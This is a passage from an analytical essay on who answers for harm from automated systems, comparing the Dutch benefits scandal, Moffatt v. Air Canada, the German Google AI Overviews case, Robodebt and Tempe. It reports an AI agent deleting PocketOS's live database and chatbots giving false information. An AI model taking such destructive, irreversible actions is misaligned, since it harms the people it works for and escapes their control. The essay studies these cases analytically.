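Software was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, a self-learning program scored applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score and that officials were not told why the program had picked a case. They were nominally in control but could not weigh the reasons for suspecting an applicant. The harshest measure, full repayment for a small error, came from officials' interpretation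 of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister afterwards. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority, itself a state body, fined the administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

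The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, though many waited years for a decision. Explanations took even longer, and some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The public now knows roughly how the system went wrong, but a parent may still not know why an official opened her case.

Such a parent, like the rejected applicant in Loi and Spielkamp's example, may get an answer that does not really explain the decision. Loi and Spielkamp add that punishing the official who used the software does not fix this. The Dutch officials who reviewed the flagged applications could not have given a parent the real reason even if they had wanted to.

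### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied. Air Canada refused, because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

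Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the company would update it, but the airline still refused to pay the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

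Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes that wording to the airline, but it is the tribunal's. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

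The ruling shows that a claimant may need to know little about a system to win. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or why the answer was wrong, yet the tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care. Liability was formally based on fault, but the tribunal inferred the fault mostly from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to defend it. This helped Moffatt, who received the money, but it also meant that Air Canada never had to explain the error.

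### Google's AI summaries, and the wait for a ruling on agents

A German court reached a similar result in 2026, when it held Google responsible for what its AI had written. One of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes. The publishers sent a formal demand, but Google did not correct the summary, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). Google's position was worse than Air Canada's in one respect, because the publishers had warned it about the specific error while there was still time to limit the harm.

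DLA Piper (2026) sees a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their chatbots say on their own websites, but cautions that neither ruling came from a high-level court and that the German case is under appeal. It also describes a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still argue about causation and foreseeability. Such a law rules out Air Canada's excuse but doesn't settle how the parties should divide the cost.

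Both of these systems only produced text. An AI agent can also delete files and send money, and the law on that is much less settled. In the best-known incident of 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* recounts that the company recovered its data from backups the agent had not reached, and that its founder blamed "systemic failures". The law firm treats who is legally responsible as an open question, and says that courts are only beginning to apply doctrines such as negligence and product liability to agents. Air Canada had only its chatbot to blame, but PocketOS's case might involve the maker of the model, the maker of the surrounding software, the hosting company and PocketOS itself.

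### The cases compared

| Case | Who designed it | Who watched it | Who took the blame | Who paid | Did the people harmed get an explanation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber | Vasquez, alone in the car; supervisors seldom reviewed the videos | Vasquez in court; the NTSB also criticised Uber and Arizona | Uber, by settlement | Yes, from the NTSB after 20 months | Partly the wrong person; an organisation paid |
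| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | The Department of Human Services | Tribunals and oversight bodies, whose findings did not stop it | Ministers and senior officials | The Australian government | Yes, from a Royal Commission in 2023 | First paid without explaining, later close to the designers answering |
| Dutch benefits affair | The tax administration | Officials who did not know why the program flagged a case | The government, parliament and courts together | The Dutch state | In general terms, but often not about their own case | Paid with only a partial explanation |
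| Moffatt, 2022–2024 | Air Canada did not say | Nobody, as far as the ruling shows | Air Canada | Air Canada, C$812.02 | No | Paid without explaining |
| Google's AI summary, 2026 | Google | The publishers, who complained | Google, which can still win its appeal | Unsettled | None reported | Held liable, with an appeal pending |

None of these cases is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because in each somebody could have known better. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software made no allowance for them. Australian officials had legal advice. Air Canada's own website contradicted its chatbot. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about older disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Closer study of these disasters, often called freak accidents, shows that someone knew about the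 danger and that organisations did not act on it for social, political or economic reasons.

So there were people who could fairly be asked for answers, but the victims mostly lacked someone with the power to demand them. The two fullest explanations came from the NTSB and the Royal Commission, which could obtain records that a private person could not. Knight Capital's failure is also easy to reconstruct, mainly because the SEC investigated before penalising the firm. People who received a settlement or a small-claims ruling got money sooner but learned less about what had happened.

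### What famous cases leave out

Five cases can't show how often each outcome occurs, and these are a skewed sample because they are famous. Investigators of a disaster look for mistakes, and in any large organisation they will find some. If a learned system caused harm although everyone took proper care, as in the leak to the two flatmates, people might put it down to bad luck and never investigate. Such a case would be an example of Matthias's gap, but it would be missing from the table. The cases are also a weak test of his argument because the largest scheme, Robodebt, was not a learning system and did exactly what its designers had programmed it to do.

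Famous cases may also make moral crumple zones look more common than they are. Elish expects them to form right after highly publicised accidents, when there is video of an operator but no analysis yet of the software. Less publicised failures may produce fewer scapegoats, or they may produce many whom nobody outside the company hears about.

The famous cases leave out harms that nobody noticed. Robodebt's victims knew something was wrong because they received a demand for money. Moffatt knew what the fare should have been and had kept a screenshot. A job applicant whom a program ranks too low gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and has no evidence to take to a tribunal. Presumably nobody usually answers for harm to such people, but famous cases can't show how many of them there are. An agency could estimate the number by re-examining a random sample of its past decisions,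 including those that drew no complaint. Companies could do the same with near misses. If Uber's car had missed Herzberg by a metre, supervisors probably wouldn't have watched the video, since they rarely watched the others.
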